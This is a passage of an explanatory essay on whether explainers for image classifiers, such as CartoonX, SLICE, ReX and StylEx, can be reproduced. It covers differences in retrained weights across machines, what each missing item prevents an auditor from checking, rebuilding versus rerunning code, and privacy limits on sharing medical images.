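The replication of CartoonX went much better. CartoonX explains a prediction by keeping only the smooth pieces of an image that matter, which makes the result look like a cartoon. *[Re] On the Reproducibility of CartoonX* describes the original code as well structured and easy to run. The replicators had to write the comparison with other explainers themselves, and some settings were unclear, but the developers answered most of their questions. The results supported all the main claims, although not every number matched. The experiments took about 38 hours on one graphics processor.

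Missing material was not the main issue in the third case. In *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'*, Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025) confirmed that SLICE, a variant of LIME, gives more consistent explanations than LIME. They disputed the claim that SLICE's explanations are also more faithful, because LIME's explanations often overlapped more with the outlines of objects. As with the brain scans, this overlap is a poor test of what a classifier used. More code would not settle the disagreement, because it is partly about the measure.

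Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but for both LICO and CartoonX, the missing code included the part that compares the method with others. The claim to outperform the alternatives depends on that code, even though a developer may consider it less important than the method itself. A replicator who rewrites it may also get different scores for the same explanation, just as different toolkits do.

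### The same code can produce a different classifier

Gundersen and colleagues do not mention trained weights in their grades. This omission is a serious gap when the study concerns an explainer, because retraining may produce a different classifier, which may need a different explanation. It is reasonable for many other AI studies, since anyone with the code and data can train the network again.

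In *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (2022), at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, trained a small CNN to distinguish cats from dogs and fixed every random seed they could. Repeated training gave exactly the same weights on any one machine, but the same code and the same 2,000 photographs gave completely different weights on two different machines. The accuracy was similar, at 84.9% and 83.6%. When given a photograph of a chow, one network labelled it a dog with 88% confidence, the other labelled it a cat with 76% confidence, and their Grad-CAM maps also differed.

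The pretrained networks behaved very differently from the ones they had to train. They ran Inception V3, with its published weights, on a range of processors. For a photograph of a spaniel and a kitten, the confidence in "cocker spaniel" was 56.76% on both machines in their table, differing only after the fourth decimal place.

A few photographs are too few to estimate how often retraining changes a label. The researchers also used the software of the time, and newer versions may offer better control. But the cause is general. Processors add long lists of numbers in different orders and round the results slightly differently, and thousands of training steps can amplify these tiny differences. To make a prediction, a network goes through its layers only once, so the differences stay tiny.

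Removing the variation can also require changing the network. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich obtained identical results from a small version of the CNN Xception on a graphics processor only after they replaced one type of layer and removed the connections that skip layers. They write that the modified network had little in common with the original.

Missing weights matter for any claim about a single image. ReX found four separate explanations in a photograph of a starfish. If an auditor retrains the classifier and finds two, either ReX is unreliable or the new network has learned fewer ways to recognise a starfish, and she cannot tell which without the original weights. She can still check averages by training several networks and seeing whether the published figure falls within their range. That takes more work and tests a different claim, that the method tends to give such results on networks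 of this type.

### What a check of the causal methods requires

The causal methods differ a lot in how much material an auditor needs for a check. Some work directly on the classifier, while others use additional networks that the auditor must obtain or train.

| Method | Classifiers in the published tests | Images | What else a repeat needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | Standard networks with public weights | Public collections | Nothing trained |
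| CexCNN | Several CNNs | Several datasets | Nothing trained |
| O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' generator | Small CNNs | Digits and clothing, open to anyone | Encoder and generator |
| StylEx | Classifiers of faces, animals, leaves and medical images | Some public, some restricted | Encoder and generator |
| CECAS | Face classifiers | CelebA-HQ, for non-commercial research | Network that separates causal from spurious factors, auxiliary classifier, diffusion model |
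| Counterfactuals built from ReX's explanations | Two existing CNNs | Public archives of brain scans and skin images | ReX's explanations of the reference images |

ReX is the easiest of these to check. Chockler and colleagues have released the tool as open source, and the classifiers and image collections in their tests are public, so an auditor can install the Python package *ReX* and run it on the same photographs. She still has to match the version and the settings, since the package has many options. The published comparison used the default settings and the default weights from a standard library, but developers can change defaults later, so she needs the version numbers to identify which ones were used.

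Debbi links to code for CexCNN on GitHub. Because the method needs no extra network, an auditor with this code and the same trained CNN should be able to recompute the score of every filter.

Kelly and colleagues link to an archive that, according to the paper, contains their complete code and details of how they prepared the data. The archive is listed under "Anonymous Authors", which suits anonymous peer review, so the researchers will need to make sure that a permanent copy remains available. The paper specifies no licence. The researchers trained no classifiers of their own, which removes one source of variation. The skin images came already divided into training and test sets. For the brain scans, the researchers followed an earlier study and used 80% of the patients for training and 20% for testing.

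To repeat the experiment, an auditor would need the list of test patients as well as the percentage. There are 110 patients, with 20 to 88 slices each, and the 560 test slices apparently come from the 22 or so patients the classifier had not seen. An auditor who chose her own 22 would probably include many from the training set. The classifier might classify their scans with unusually high confidence, and changing its label might then take a larger edit.

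Kelly and colleagues describe their procedure as deterministic, which makes it easier to check than a generator. But ReX, which supplies the explanations it starts from, splits images at random, so an exact repeat also requires the stored explanations or ReX's random seed. Repeating their comparison with a GAN and a diffusion model also requires the models they trained, because a newly trained GAN might do better or worse than theirs.

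That problem is more serious for methods in which the generator is itself part of the explainer. If an auditor retrains StylEx, the control that added glasses the first time may have a different number, or its effect may be split between two controls. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' factors can come out as different mixtures that fit the same images equally well. With CECAS, a new network could separate causal from spurious features differently. In each case, the auditor could not compare the explanations one by one and would have to compare something coarser, such as how many labels ten changes can flip or which features people name.

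### What each missing item prevents

| Missing item | What an auditor can still do | What she cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer's code | Write her own version from the paper | Whether a different result comes from the method or from her version |
| Classifier's weights | Train similar networks and compare averages | Whether the published explanation of a particular image was right |
| Generator's weights | Train another generator | Whether the published edits came from the classifier or from a quirk of that generator |
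| Images | Test the method on other images | Whether the published scores are correct |
| List of training and test images | Make a new division | Whether the test used images the classifier had already seen |
| Settings and software versions | Try several plausible combinations | Which combination produced the published figures |
| Licence | Read the code | Whether she may adapt it and publish her version |

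Some missing items are harder to replace than others. If a setting is missing and the method is as fast as ReX, an auditor can try ten plausible values in an afternoon. If none of them gives the published result, she has useful evidence about that result. She cannot recover lost weights, and lost patient images are nearly as hard to replace.

A mismatch is also harder to explain when more than one item is missing. Suppose the developer of a pneumonia explainer publishes a heat map in which 70% of the highlighted area lies in the lungs, and an auditor gets 40%. If she has everything but the settings, she can vary them and see whether any choice gives 70%. If she also lacks the weights and the scans, the difference could come from the settings, the classifier, the patients or an error by either side, so she can conclude almost nothing about the explainer.

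### Is rebuilding a better test than rerunning?

Some researchers would reply that an auditor does not need the code, because the paper should be enough to rebuild the method, and rebuilding it tests more than rerunning the original program. If that program has a bug, rerunning it will produce the same wrong number. Gundersen and colleagues likewise regard repeating a result with the original program as insufficient, because the program may contain errors or may not implement the method in the paper.

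Methods can be rebuilt without the original code. Edward Raff tried this with 255 machine learning papers and succeeded with 63.5%. That figure may overstate the general rate, since he worked for years on methods that suited his own software library. In three studies, researchers ran shared code and data and could repeat only 25%, 26% and 32% of the work they selected. These samples differ too much from Raff's for a fair comparison, but having the code clearly does not guarantee that the work can be repeated.

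The ReX paper gives conflicting rules for responsibility, so two programmers who rebuilt the method from the paper could get different explanations. If their results differed from the published ones, they could not tell from the paper whether the method or its description was at fault, but they can find out from the open code. Someone who only ran the code would not notice the conflict, which emerges when somebody reads the paper closely enough to rebuild the method.

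Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 100 published explainers work as their papers claim. Rebuilding all 100 reproduces the results of 30 that work and, by luck, five that don't. Rerunning the original code reproduces the results of 45 that work, but also 25 that don't, because a bug in the code gives the same result each time.

| | Of those that reproduce, share that work | Of those that do not, share that work |
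|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding from the paper | 30 of 35 (86%) | 20 of 65 (31%) |
| Rerunning the code | 45 of 70 (64%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |

A successful rebuild is stronger evidence for an explainer than a successful rerun, but a failed rerun is stronger evidence against it than a failed rebuild. The percentages depend on the assumptions, but the pattern holds whenever rebuilding is harder than rerunning and a rerun repeats the original code's bugs. The replication of LICO illustrates the weakness in the top row.

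The argument for rebuilding holds when the rebuild succeeds, but it doesn't justify withholding code. An auditor with the code can run the original program on the original weights, run her own version on the same images, and look for the first step where their results differ. Without the code, she has no program to compare her version with.

If developers of causal explainers published the sets of pixels and the edited images, outsiders could check many individual results even where the code is missing. One run of the classifier can test whether a set of pixels is enough for a label, however the explainer found the set. These checks would not show whether the developers had selected their best examples, or whether the method would work on new images.

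### When the images are of patients

Privacy often gives developers of medical explainers a good reason not to publish their data. Gundersen and colleagues want open code and data to be the default, but they accept that protecting privacy can make sharing impossible and that this is typical of medical studies. Removing names is not always enough, since a three-dimensional head scan can contain a recognisable face. A generator's weights can be sensitive too, because generators sometimes memorise and reproduce training images.

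Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding the rest. A program that ranks pixels contains no patient data, and neither does a list of settings or software versions. A developer can describe the division into training and test sets with anonymous codes that only people with permission to see the scans can interpret. Privacy therefore cannot explain why only 12% of the clinical prediction studies shared code.

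Several arrangements allow at least a partial check of the results themselves. Simkó and colleagues suggest that researchers who use private data should also test on a public dataset, or at least name a comparable one. Testing on public scans shows whether the method works on other data, but a failure there would not prove that the private results were wrong. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich similarly describe replication on new patients, for cases where the original data must stay closed, as a way to find out whether the conclusions also hold for those patients.

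Controlled access comes closer to allowing a full check. UK Biobank, the source of some of the eye images for StylEx, gives its data to researchers whose projects it approves, so an independent team can use the original images under conditions that protect the patients. But reviewing applications takes time, and a journalist or a small patients' group may not qualify.

A hospital could also keep the scans and run the auditor's program on its own computers, returning summary figures such as the average size of the explanations. This suits ReX particularly well because ReX needs only the classifier's labels. The auditor would have to trust that the hospital had used the right scans and classifier. She could add public scans for which she already knows the correct output, but a hospital determined to cheat could treat those differently.

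A simpler option is to publish the explanations without the scans. A sufficient explanation is a list of pixel positions, which usually reveals far less about a patient than the picture does. In a study like the one on brain tumours, an outsider could use these lists and the radiologists' outlines to recompute the sizes, the number of separate areas and the Dice coefficients, but could not confirm that the pixels were enough to produce the label "tumour", because that requires the scan.
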